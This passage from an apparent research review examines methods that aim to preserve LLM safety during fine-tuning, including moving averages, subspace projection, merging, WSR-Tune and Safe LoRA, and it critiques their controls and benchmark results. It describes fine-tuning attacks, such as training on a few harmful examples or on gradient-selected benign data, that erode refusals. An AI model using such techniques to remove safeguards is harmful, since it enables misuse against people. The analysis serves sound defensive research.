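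Some of the results look like those of a model that hardly changed. On Alpaca, the moving average scored 5.38 on MT-Bench, almost the same as the untuned model's 5.40. On a dataset of ten conversations that train the model to act as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", plain fine-tuning gave an MT-Bench score of 3.03 and an ASR of 45.8%, while the moving average gave 4.62 and 0%.

The Dolly results don't fit this explanation. Raising η to 0.4 should have kept the model closer to its starting point and its MT-Bench score closer to 5.40, but the score fell to 3.29. Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong average interferes with learning the new task, but that can't explain the fall if learning Dolly lowers the score. Widespread refusal could produce both the low score and the 0% ASR. Fraser and colleagues point out that a model would score perfectly on any safety benchmark if it refused everything.

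A simpler procedure in the same paper did about as well on safety. Kim and colleagues merged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones and report an ASR below 3% when the two were weighted equally, with relatively steady MT-Bench scores. This is the scaled-back control at α = 0.5, and a moving average should have to outperform it.

### The safety basin

To explain why gentler training is safer, Kim and colleagues use the idea of a "safety basin", which comes from Peng and colleagues. They took the weights θ of a chat model, picked a random direction d, scaled it to the size of each layer's weights, and measured the ASR of

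θ + α · d

for many values of α. Near α = 0 the ASR stayed low. Beyond a certain distance it rose almost like a step. They found this pattern in all four chat models they tested, while performance on general abilities was best at α = 0 and declined gradually. Yang and colleagues later turned the idea into a formal definition, still with random directions, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists it among the current explanations of safety loss.

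According to this idea, fine-tuning is safe as long as the model stays inside the basin, and a model that learns nothing never leaves it.

How far the weights can move before safety breaks also depends heavily on the direction they move in. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights, safety disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, while MT-Bench scores fell more slowly. Harmful training breaks safety after a much smaller change. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmful examples for five epochs, following the 2023 experiments, which had used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of ten. With those settings, training takes five steps and each weight can move by roughly 0.00025, a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation. ASR rose from 0.2% to 85.2%.

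Training on 100 harmful examples for five epochs produced an attack success rate of 95.4%. With 100 safe examples added and ten epochs of training, the rate was 0.2%. The safe examples evidently changed the result, but the experiment included no useful task, so it doesn't show whether a customer's model would also have learned its task.

Kim and colleagues' results also count against equating a small change with a safe one, since general restraint evidently made the model less useful without making it much safer. On Dolly, the L2 penalty lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 3.81 but reduced the number of harmful answers only from 83 to 75. A-GEM had the same MT-Bench score as the L2 penalty on Dolly, with only three harmful answers. On Alpaca, the L2 penalty lowered the score from 4.98 to 4.13 and left ASR unchanged at 18.46%.

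The other result concerns ORCA, a large collection of instructions and answers from Microsoft Research. ASR was 0% after training on 15,000 ORCA examples and 0.19% after training on 50,000, with MT-Bench scores of 4.83 and 5.04. The larger sample is more than three times the size of Dolly, so a long run of ordinary training doesn't necessarily weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA was not similar enough to safety data to explain the result. ORCA may also have taught the model little, like the self-written answers that Fraser and colleagues tested, but the MT-Bench scores aren't enough to determine that here either.

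Distance can still be informative within a single set of experiments. Kim and colleagues found that ASR tended to rise with the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights, but the L2 and ORCA results are reasons not to assume this holds for other methods or datasets.

### Low learning rates preserve harmful behaviour too

Guan and colleagues studied an attack that uses only harmless-looking data. They scored each Dolly example by the size of the gradient it produces, adjusted for the length of its answer, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100. Harmfulness averaged 3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 after training on 100 random examples. So the choice of data can matter a lot even with the same number of examples.

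They then varied the learning rate and batch size. Harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵, so they suggested a cautious learning rate as a simple defence. They reported only harmfulness for this sweep, so it is unclear how much a customer's model would learn at a cautious rate. Among batch sizes from 2 to 40, harmfulness peaked between 10 and 20, but when the selected examples made up 1% of a larger Dolly sample, smaller batches led to more harmfulness.

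Their most useful experiment for interpreting learning rates starts from a model that the attack has already made harmful. They fine-tuned it again on 2,000 clinical questions and answers:

| Learning rate of the second training | Harmfulness afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.39 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.20 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.78 |

A model trained on the clinical data without the attack scored 1.31. The lowest learning rate left the most harm because it preserved the most of the model's earlier behaviour. A low learning rate therefore works as a safety measure only when the starting model is safe.

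### Variation between runs and settings

Fraser and colleagues show how much a safety score can depend on details that researchers often treat as minor. They evaluated 150 saved copies of fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B models. They trained all of them using LoRA with a batch size of 64 and a fixed learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and they list the learning rate among the settings that still need study.

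Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models somewhat more harmful on average and had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges across random seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have found the opposite.

The effect of longer training is also unsettled. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness either rose or held steady after the first epoch. Kim and colleagues report that at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with longer training. The two studies used different models, benchmarks and training methods, so each result may hold in its own setting.

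Fraser and colleagues recommend changing one variable at a time, but they warn that this is harder than it sounds. With a fixed batch size and number of epochs, for example, a larger dataset also means more training steps. In a batch-size sweep, larger batches mean fewer steps unless the researcher adds epochs. Extra epochs correct for this only if they make the runs match in number of steps or, better, in score on the new task.

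Fine-tuning a closed model involves settings that nobody outside the company can see. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it became less harmful than before, which they attribute to OpenAI's built-in safeguards. A sweep on such a service would test those safeguards along with the hyperparameters.

The main results for Llama-2 on Dolly come from single runs, so we can judge their reliability only by the size of the gaps. Tuning cut the number of harmful answers from 83 to 24 out of 520. That drop of 11.3 percentage points is larger than the nine-point spread between seeds in the noisiest setting that Fraser and colleagues tested, so tuning probably does reduce ASR. The moving average cut the number further, from 24 to 14. That gap is less than two standard errors even before counting variation between training runs, and a second seed could erase it.

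## Controls that match the size of the weight change

Many protective methods assume that safety depends on particular directions in the weights, so they can block movement along those directions and let the model learn in the others. But blocking part of an update also makes it smaller, so researchers need a comparison update of the same reduced size whose directions have nothing to do with safety.

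*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) describes a strict control of this kind, for models that learn from their own judgements of their own answers. The researchers record the distance mₛ that the defended model moves at each training step s. They then train a second model with no defence and rescale each of its steps to the same length:

step used = (mₛ / ‖ordinary step‖) · ordinary step

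If the second model does just as well, the defence worked by making the weight updates smaller. The studies of safe fine-tuning below use looser controls.

### Projecting updates onto alignment directions

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested an assumption behind Safe LoRA and several other methods, that the difference between a model's base and chat versions contains the directions that matter to safety. For each weight matrix, the procedure is:

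1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights. The result is the alignment update, Δ_A.
2. Split Δ_A into simple pieces with a singular value decomposition: Δ_A = σ₁u₁z₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂z₂ᵀ + … Each piece changes the layer's output along one direction, uᵢ, and σᵢ is its size. The largest piece comes first.
3. Put the first k directions side by side in a matrix U_k. The projection P_k = U_k U_kᵀ keeps whatever lies along those directions and removes the rest.
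4. Fine-tune the chat model, and call the resulting weight change Δ_T.
5. Add back only part of Δ_T to the chat model. Parallel projection keeps P_k Δ_T, the part along the alignment directions, and orthogonal projection keeps the remainder, Δ_T − P_k Δ_T.

The energy-kept ratio measures how much of the update survives a parallel projection:

energy kept = ‖P_k Δ_T‖² / ‖Δ_T‖²

Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the researchers repeated the tests with base models that they had trained only on safe answers.

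The experiments used two controls. Random-K uses k directions chosen at random from the full list for Δ_A instead of the first k, and Random uses the first k directions of a matrix of random numbers. If the alignment directions are specific to safety, keeping or removing them should affect harmfulness and task scores differently from keeping or removing the control directions.

Removing the same number of directions doesn't guarantee that two removals are the same size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, removed chosen directions from a model's internal activations and used random ones as a control. The random directions captured only a tiny share of the activations' squared length and the chosen ones much more, so the two removals differed in size as well as direction.

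Ponkshe and colleagues largely avoided this problem. The energy each subspace kept rose in proportion to k and was about the same for all three kinds of subspace, so half of the directions always held about half of the energy. The energy kept was also about the same for harmful and useful updates, which already counts against the idea that harmful training moves the weights in special directions.

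### Learning and harm fall together

The researchers tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 20,000 maths problems, on 4,000 harmful examples, and on a mixture of the two that was 20% harmful. They measured learning on GSM8K and harmfulness on AdvBench, where GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5.

These are results for the mixture with half of the directions kept. Each cell gives the GSM8K score and then the average harmfulness.

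| Model | Start | Full update | Half, alignment | Half, Random-K | Half, Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% / 2.80 | 37% / 3.60 | 25% / 3.05 | 22% / 3.03 | 22% / 3.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% / 1.74 | 30% / 3.08 | 25% / 2.15 | 26% / 2.09 | 25% / 2.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% / 1.47 | 73% / 1.99 | 65% / 1.69 | 64% / 1.62 | 64% / 1.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% / 1.30 | 81% / 1.96 | 75% / 1.60 | 76% / 1.46 | 75% / 1.48 |

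The table leaves out Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for which the paper prints two different sets of maths scores. The paper's text describes this experiment as removing alignment directions, but the scores rise as the listed share of directions increases, so they must come from keeping that share rather than removing it.

The random projections alone would look like a moderately good defence. With half of the random directions kept, Llama-2-7B had an acquisition share of 0.50 and a harmfulness share of 0.31. Random directions contain no information about safety, so a method with similar results may only be discarding part of the update.

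Ponkshe and colleagues report that removing the alignment directions lowered maths scores faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. Targeting the alignment directions therefore reduced learning more without adding any safety. The pattern is clearest in the printed scores for Llama-3.2-1B. With a quarter of the directions kept, it scored 20% on maths with the alignment directions and 16% with either random set, and its harmfulness was 2.90 in all three cases. In the larger models, maths scores differ by only a point or two.

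One result, however, suggests that the alignment directions matter more for harm than for maths in Llama-2-7B. When the model trained only on harmful examples, half of the alignment directions gave a harmfulness score of 2.61, compared with 2.09 and 2.15 for the random sets. After maths training, the same directions gave accuracy only one point higher than random ones. The difference disappeared when the training data were mixed.

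In two Qwen models, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about a point at every setting, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests, so neither lost ability nor over-refusal explains the results. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-1.5B didn't separate safety from learning.

The researchers also measured how much the main directions of different weight updates overlap. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training and safety training should change the weights in many of the same directions, with opposite effects. In the chat models, the largest overlap was instead between harmful training and maths training. Both were short fine-tuning runs from the same model, which may explain part of the overlap.

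A similar test found that internal activations for harmful requests and maths questions occupy overlapping subspaces. Cao and colleagues' probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after fine-tuning. The two results are compatible because two groups of points can lie in the same plane and still fall on opposite sides of a line.

### Limits of the projection study

Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, in models of up to seven billion parameters with public base and chat versions. They took their candidate directions only from alignment and safety training, so directions found another way might separate safety from learning better. They also projected the updates after training. Restricting the weights during training could let the model learn the task in the remaining directions, which editing the updates afterwards can't do. The tables give a single score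 for each setting, so small differences between subspaces may be due to chance.

Some methods find their directions in another way, but they are not reliably better. SaLoRA, for example, calculates its protected subspace from activations. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that SaLoRA did worse than all the other baselines in the paper.

### Merging with the starting model

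The simplest way to shrink an update is to average the fine-tuned weights with the starting model's. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) proposed this as a protective method in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. It is the same as the scaled-back control, except that the scaling factor is called λ instead of α. The method uses no safety data and cannot distinguish safe directions from unsafe ones.

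The revised version of the study fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use. It tried nine values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and sensibly chose the one with the best task score on validation data rather than the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

The table shows the six cases, out of twelve, in which plain fine-tuning raised ASR by more than three points. Each cell gives the task score followed by the ASR on the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments, averaged over three training runs. The medical score measures similarity to reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

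| Task and model | Start | Plain fine-tuning | Merged | Acquisition share | Harmfulness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Llama-3-8B | 61.3% / 1.2% | 67.8% / 12.4% | 69.2% / 6.4% | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| Medical, Llama-3-8B | 0.524 / 1.2% | 0.571 / 38.9% | 0.574 / 4.1% | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Code, Llama-3-8B | 71.6% / 1.2% | 74.2% / 11.7% | 75.3% / 4.3% | 1.44 | 0.29 |
| Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% / 9.1% | 65.9% / 17.9% | 67.0% / 12.3% | 1.02 | 0.37 |
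| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.527 / 9.1% | 0.575 / 12.4% | 0.572 / 11.1% | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Code, Gemma-2-2B | 52.0% / 0% | 52.6% / 5.8% | 53.0% / 3.0% | 1.61 | 0.53 |

Merging clearly reduced the safety losses more than the task gains. The merged models learned about as much as the plain ones, or slightly more, while their ASR rose 8% to 61% as much. The acquisition shares for code mean little because the plain models gained so little, but this is less of a problem for the reasoning and medical results. For Llama-3 on medical advice, merging removed nearly all the safety damage without lowering the task score.

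These results set a high standard for other methods. On the medical task, merging cut ASR from 39% to 4% with full learning, and it did so by shrinking every part of the update equally. The same result from another defence would therefore not be strong evidence that the defence had found the weights responsible for safety.

However, the size of the benefit is uncertain. On the same medical task, two more elaborate merging formulas gave Llama-3 slightly higher task scores (0.576 and 0.579) but ASRs of 23% and 24%. Because small differences in task score accompanied large differences in safety, a λ chosen by task score alone may be safe partly by luck. Merging can also fail. In the experiment by Prashant and colleagues, the merged model lost more general ability than the plain one.

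General regularization during training didn't have the same effect. On Llama-3 reasoning, weight decay and dropout each matched the plain model's task score, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 12.4% to 30.7% with weight decay and 36.0% with dropout.

Farn and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so plain fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have worked as well as merging. They also trained only on harmless data and tested only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks. By the four tests, we cannot tell whether merging protects safety.

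*SafeMERGE* (2025) proposes merging only selected layers with those of a model that has had extra safety training. That training could improve safety by itself, so ordinary merging with the starting model would be a useful comparison.

### Changing coordinates before protecting weights

In October 2026, *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* introduced WSR-Tune, a method that responds to the finding that safety and learning are entangled. The researchers argue that safety is spread over many weights in a model's ordinary coordinates, and that a change of coordinates can concentrate it in fewer. For each selected layer, WSR-Tune works as follows:

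1. Run harmful requests paired with refusals through the model, and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix H.
2. Find the directions along which those inputs are strongest, using the decomposition H Hᵀ = U Σ Uᵀ.
3. Rewrite the weights W as W̃ = W U. Each new coefficient connects one of these input directions to one output. The model's behaviour is unchanged, because multiplying by Uᵀ recovers W.
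4. Measure how strongly each coefficient affects the error on the safety examples, and freeze the top 10%.
5. Fine-tune the remaining coefficients on the task.

Ponkshe and colleagues kept or removed each direction for an entire layer. WSR-Tune freezes individual coefficients, so it can protect different input directions for different outputs.

The most informative control applies the same scoring and freezing to the original weights, without the change of coordinates. These results are for Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K. ASR is the attack success rate, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

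| Method | GSM8K | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.17% | 20.78% |
| Freezing in the original coordinates | 40.41% | 9.17% |
| WSR-Tune, 10% frozen | 38.99% | 6.90% |
| WSR-Tune, 30% frozen | 40.41% | 8.07% |
| Protecting safety neurons | 40.33% | 15.77% |
| AsFT | 19.71% | 5.27% |
| SafeDelta | 19.79% | 5.57% |

WSR-Tune lowered ASR by 13.9 points, of which 11.6 came from freezing in the original coordinates. Switching to the new coordinates lowered ASR by the other 2.3 points, but also lowered the maths score by 1.4 points. The 30% setting had the same maths score as freezing in the original coordinates, so the two can be compared at equal learning. Its ASR was 1.1 points lower.

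That difference is small compared with the variation between versions of WSR-Tune. Rotating the output side of the weights, which should add no information about safety, raised ASR from 6.90% to between 8.2% and 8.4%. Versions that used less safety data had ASRs between 6.1% and 9.1%. All versions stayed below 9.17%, so the new coordinates probably help a little, but each result comes from one training run.

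The choice of coordinates looks much more important in the paper's opening comparison. On a different version of Llama-2-7B, freezing 10% of the weights gave an attack success rate of 33.95% in the original coordinates and 14.67% in the new ones. But that table has no task scores, so we can't tell whether the two models learned the task equally well.

The researchers also tested whether the protection is selective by measuring, on new data, how much of the activations' energy fell in the protected part. For safety examples the share rose from 32% in the original coordinates to 53% in the new ones, for maths it rose from 29% to 36%, and the ratio of the two rose from 1.12 to 1.48. WSR-Tune therefore favours safety more than ordinary freezing does, but it also restricts more of what the model uses for maths, which fits its lower score. The researchers say that this does not imply complete separation.

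Two controls are missing, and the first is a run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen. The AdamW optimizer adjusts step sizes separately for each coordinate, so changing coordinates changes how the model trains even without any protection. This could explain why freezing 1% of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%, with an attack success rate of 6.82%. The second control is a run that replaces the input directions from safety data with random ones, which would show whether the safety directions matter.

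The paper also doesn't report scores from before fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 20% on GSM8K in the projection study. If it started near 20% here too, AsFT and SafeDelta had the lowest ASRs in the table because the models trained with them learned nothing, and WSR-Tune's acquisition share would be about 0.90. The researchers rank methods by adding the reduction in ASR to the change in accuracy, both relative to plain fine-tuning. On that measure, a model that learns nothing gets a positive score whenever plain fine-tuning raises ASR by more points than it raises accuracy.

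Plain full fine-tuning was also a weak baseline in some comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B, WSR-Tune scored 13.7% on a harder maths benchmark with an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.6%, beating plain full fine-tuning, which scored 12.1% with an ASR of 9.3%. But plain LoRA, in the same paper, scored 25.3% with an ASR of 5.8%.

WSR-Tune's best result is on Llama-2-13B-Chat, where it scored 49.6% on GSM8K with an attack success rate of 1.4%, compared with 45.9% and 10.0% for plain fine-tuning. The low attack success rate is unlikely to reflect a failure to learn, because the GSM8K score is well above the 28.4% that AsFT and SafeDelta both reached, which is probably close to the starting score. The verdict on WSR-Tune is still "cannot be told", because the control in the original coordinates covers only the 7B model and the improvement may come from freezing rather than from the new coordinates.

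### What theory says about the trade-off

In their theory of safety-capability trade-offs, Chen and colleagues analyse two ways of protecting a model. They define the safety gap as how far the model's error on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible error, and the capability gap as the same measure for the new task.

In the first case, the developer adds a safety penalty:

task loss + λ · loss on substitute safety data

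The theory assumes that the model can represent the desired answers to both kinds of data and that log probabilities are bounded, which in the proof means that no answer becomes almost impossible. It also assumes that training finds the best solution. The safety gap then has an upper bound that falls as λ rises and grows with the mismatch between the substitute data and the original safety data. For the task,

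capability gap ≤ λ · Σ D(x) · KL(safety answers to x | task answers to x)

The sum covers only requests x that appear in both datasets, and D(x) is how often x appears in the safety data. If the datasets share no requests, the bound is zero, and the model can learn the task perfectly at any λ. The theory therefore doesn't imply that learning always reduces safety. Its results are upper bounds, which limit how large the losses can be but don't prove that any loss is unavoidable.

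The second case is closer to the controls in this section. The developer uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance ε of the starting model. Chen and colleagues assume that the safety error changes by at most L for each unit of distance, so the safety gap grows by at most L · ε. They also assume that the task error is smooth, with its slope changing at a rate of at most M. If g is the slope of the task error at the starting model, their theorem guarantees that training reduces the task error by at least

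‖g‖² / (2M)

This can't hold for every ε, since a model with ε = 0 can't learn anything. The guarantee needs enough room for a step of length ‖g‖/M. For a smaller ε, the same assumptions guarantee a reduction of only

ε · ‖g‖ − M · ε² / 2

which shrinks to zero along with ε. Near the starting model, the limit on harm and the guaranteed learning both shrink roughly in proportion to the distance allowed. A method that only restricts distance can thus always guarantee safety by preventing learning.

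The paper's experiments also found that this restriction limits capability gains. Penalising distance from the original weights kept the safety gap small but left a larger capability gap than training with a safety penalty. Because the experiments measured prediction error rather than harmful answers, and the "safety" data were ORCA's general instructions, the results support the mathematics more than any claim about refusals.

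Protecting fixed directions may not work at all, according to more recent theory. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that an update can start at right angles to the safety directions and still curve into them as training continues. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning changes which weights safety is most sensitive to, concentrating the sensitivity in late layers. A method that chooses which weights to protect only once, before training, could therefore be protecting the wrong ones by the end.

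The first of these papers also derives a law in which the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time. If the law held exactly, a run half as long would do a sixteenth of the damage, and early stopping would look very safe even when the model had already learned much of the task. Experiments don't show such a regular pattern. Fraser and colleagues sometimes saw harmfulness level off after one epoch, and Kim and colleagues saw it fall.

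*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning with answers a program can check need not reduce safety if the reward is statistically independent of safety and a KL penalty limits how much the model changes. Maths problems may come close to that independence, but general instructions probably don't, because a reward for helpful answers can also favour answering harmful requests.

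## Safe LoRA retested with accuracy as the anchor

Published results for Safe LoRA conflict. It kept 95% of the normal gain on dialogue summaries in the original tests, but none on maths in Entesari and Fazlyab's retest. In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council compared Safe LoRA with plain LoRA on four models and four tasks with checkable answers. They argue that researchers should set a target for task performance before comparing safety, since developers usually choose training settings by task performance.

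### The design

The models were the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Two of the tasks, GSM8K and Science10k (a set of science questions with worked answers), require written reasoning. Of the other two, ARC requires only a single letter, and BoolQ requires only "True" or "False" in answer to a question about a short passage. The researchers also trained on Alpaca, but only to study safety scores, because it has no standard test of correctness.

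For each model and dataset, they used LoRA at ranks 16 and 64, applied either to two kinds of attention matrix or to every linear layer. They trained each of these four settings for five epochs and saved a copy, or checkpoint, after each epoch, which gave 20 plain LoRA checkpoints per model and dataset. Safe LoRA edits the weight change after training, so they could apply it to the same runs.

The safety test had 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks: 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, 500 from a second BeaverTails set that GPT-4o had sorted for clearly harmful intent, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and SORRY-Bench's own evaluator labelled whether the model had complied. The harm rates below come from Llama Guard.

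### Choosing a checkpoint by safety or by accuracy

For plain LoRA, Vishnubhotla and colleagues report the most accurate checkpoint. For Safe LoRA they report two, the least harmful and the most accurate. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K:

| Checkpoint | Maths score | Harmful answers | Acquisition share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.94% | 5.11% | 0 |
| Plain LoRA, most accurate | 68.46% | 6.93% | 1 |
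| Safe LoRA, least harmful | 49.73% | 2.50% | 0.17 |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.78% | 3.18% | 0.97 |

A researcher who chose the checkpoint by safety alone would report a harm rate of 2.50% for a model that had made only 17% of the normal gain. Choosing by accuracy instead raises harm by 0.68 points and the maths score by 18 points. So even with the same method, model and dataset, the choice of checkpoint can determine whether a researcher mistakes failure to learn for preserved safety. This is the most extreme of the eight results on GSM8K and Science10k. In the other seven, the least harmful checkpoint had an acquisition share of at least 0.69.

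The most accurate Safe LoRA checkpoint gave about 69 fewer harmful answers out of 1,840 than plain LoRA. The choice of questions can't explain a gap that large. But the paper reports no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much of the gap depends on the random seed. The model was also safer after fine-tuning than before, which may reflect over-refusal. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that would test this, but the study used only the harmful ones.

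The researchers report accuracy on the same questions they used to choose the most accurate checkpoints, so the best of 20 scores will be slightly inflated. This should affect the most accurate plain and Safe LoRA checkpoints about equally. But the least harmful Safe LoRA checkpoint has an unmatched advantage, because the table doesn't include the least harmful plain checkpoint. One of the 20 plain checkpoints might have had equally low harm and a maths score near 50%.

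### How much of the gain was formatting

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.94% on GSM8K in this study but 82.4% in the ASCENT paper. Even after plain fine-tuning, its score in this study was below 82.4%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues extracted each final answer by matching text patterns, and acknowledge that differences in format may have led them to underestimate some models.

Some starting scores were worse than guessing. Llama-1B scored 19.28% on ARC, where most questions have four options, and 42.12% on BoolQ, where there are two. These models must often have failed to answer in the expected format, so fine-tuning partly taught them that format, as with Lisa's sentiment task.

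Llama-8B's acquisition share of 0.97 is therefore only weak evidence that it could have learned a difficult new skill with Safe LoRA.

Formatting might also explain why Safe LoRA beat plain LoRA on maths in both Qwen models. If plain fine-tuning fixed the format but damaged some existing ability, a smaller weight change could fix the format with less damage.

### Results on the two reasoning tasks

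Each pair of numbers is the task score followed by the percentage of harmful answers, with the most accurate checkpoint for each method.

| Task and model | Start | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | Acquisition share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-1B | 9.7 / 9.4 | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 | 0.88 | Cannot be told |
| GSM8K, Llama-8B | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 0.97 | Cannot be told |
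| GSM8K, Qwen-4B | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 1.42 | Cannot be told |
| GSM8K, Qwen-8B | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 1.15 | Cannot be told |
| Science10k, Llama-1B | 26.1 / 9.4 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 0.73 | Fails |
| Science10k, Llama-8B | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 0.84 | Fails |
| Science10k, Qwen-4B | 29.5 / 27.0 | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 1.03 | Cannot be told |
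| Science10k, Qwen-8B | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 0.97 | Fails |

No result passes, mainly because the researchers did not repeat any runs. The plain baseline is better than in most papers that propose methods, because they tuned its rank, layers and training length by task score. But they used only one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Llama-8B on GSM8K comes closest to passing, and Llama-1B on the same task is nearly as close. In the three Qwen results marked "cannot be told", plain fine-tuning did almost no damage or made the model much safer, so there was little damage for Safe LoRA to prevent. Plain LoRA on maths lowered Qwen-4B's harm rate from 27.0% to 8.5%.

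On Science10k, Llama-1B was somewhat safer with Safe LoRA than with plain LoRA, but its accuracy rose only 73% as much. Safe LoRA therefore fails on learning here, though it might still be safer than a plain LoRA checkpoint with the same accuracy.

The two 8B models did worse with Safe LoRA, learning less science and giving more harmful answers than with plain LoRA. Choosing the least harmful Safe LoRA checkpoint doesn't make either model better than plain LoRA on both measures. For Qwen-8B, that checkpoint scored 67.8% with 6.6% harmful answers, still worse than plain LoRA on both. For Llama-8B, it gave about six fewer harmful answers than plain LoRA, but its accuracy was 6.3 points lower.

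It isn't clear that the projection caused this. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose Safe LoRA partly because it edits a finished model, which allows a direct before-and-after comparison. But their table reports the best checkpoint for each method, chosen separately, so the two checkpoints being compared may also differ in rank, layers or epoch. Scores for the same checkpoint before and after the edit would separate the projection's effect from the effects of those differences.

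*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for comparing repair methods, reports a better result on maths. With Llama-3.1-8B, Safe LoRA scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K than plain fine-tuning, matching another method. Because this gain is not relative to the starting model, Safe LoRA may have restored maths ability that fine-tuning had damaged.

### Harm that rises and then falls

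In most of the runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harm rose during the first epoch or two and then fell while accuracy kept improving. By the fifth epoch, both 8B models were about as safe as at the start, and Qwen-4B was safer. Only Llama-1B ended up more harmful on average. The last checkpoint generally had the highest accuracy, so a developer who chose a checkpoint by accuracy would usually have picked one from after harm had peaked.

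If harm follows this path, stopping early can produce a model that is both worse at the task and less safe. A comparison after one epoch may then measure plain fine-tuning near its most harmful point and exaggerate how much harm a protective method prevents. The 2023 experiments trained for only one epoch, and so did Seth and colleagues.

The same pattern could help explain the Science10k results. Safe LoRA removes part of the weight change, which would move the model back toward the peak if the edited model behaves like an earlier checkpoint. It may not, and the study didn't test this.

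Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the cause of the recovery is unclear. The recovery also conflicts with the same group's 2025 study, in which Fraser and colleagues saw harm rise or hold steady after the first epoch. The new study used a learning rate ten times higher, and its main judge was Llama Guard rather than the SORRY-Bench evaluator used by Fraser and colleagues. When the new study applied both judges to Llama-1B, compliance often rose between the first and fifth epochs while Llama Guard's harm rate fell. The model was answering more requests, but Llama Guard rated the answers less harmful. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from weaker answers rather than restored refusals.

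### One-letter answers that look unsafe

The results on ARC and BoolQ include by far the largest apparent benefits of Safe LoRA:

| Task and model | Start | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | Acquisition share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Llama-1B | 19.3 / 9.4 | 68.6 / 10.7 | 67.6 / 4.8 | 0.98 |
| ARC, Llama-8B | 76.4 / 5.1 | 85.6 / 6.5 | 85.6 / 5.2 | 1.00 |
| ARC, Qwen-4B | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 85.9 / 5.8 | 0.88 |
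| ARC, Qwen-8B | 86.4 / 6.8 | 91.0 / 35.8 | 91.8 / 18.6 | 1.17 |
| BoolQ, Llama-1B | 42.1 / 9.4 | 87.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 17.1 | 0.98 |
| BoolQ, Llama-8B | 72.0 / 5.1 | 90.8 / 7.8 | 90.7 / 10.0 | 0.99 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-4B | 87.2 / 27.0 | 90.1 / 5.2 | 89.9 / 5.2 | 0.96 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-8B | 87.3 / 6.8 | 91.3 / 7.1 | 90.9 / 8.2 | 0.91 |

For Qwen-4B on ARC, Safe LoRA seems to have cut harmful answers by 43 points. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers and found that models trained on ARC or BoolQ often also answered the safety questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. In one example, a user said they had killed a friend and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence. Llama-8B, trained on BoolQ, answered "FALSE", which Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

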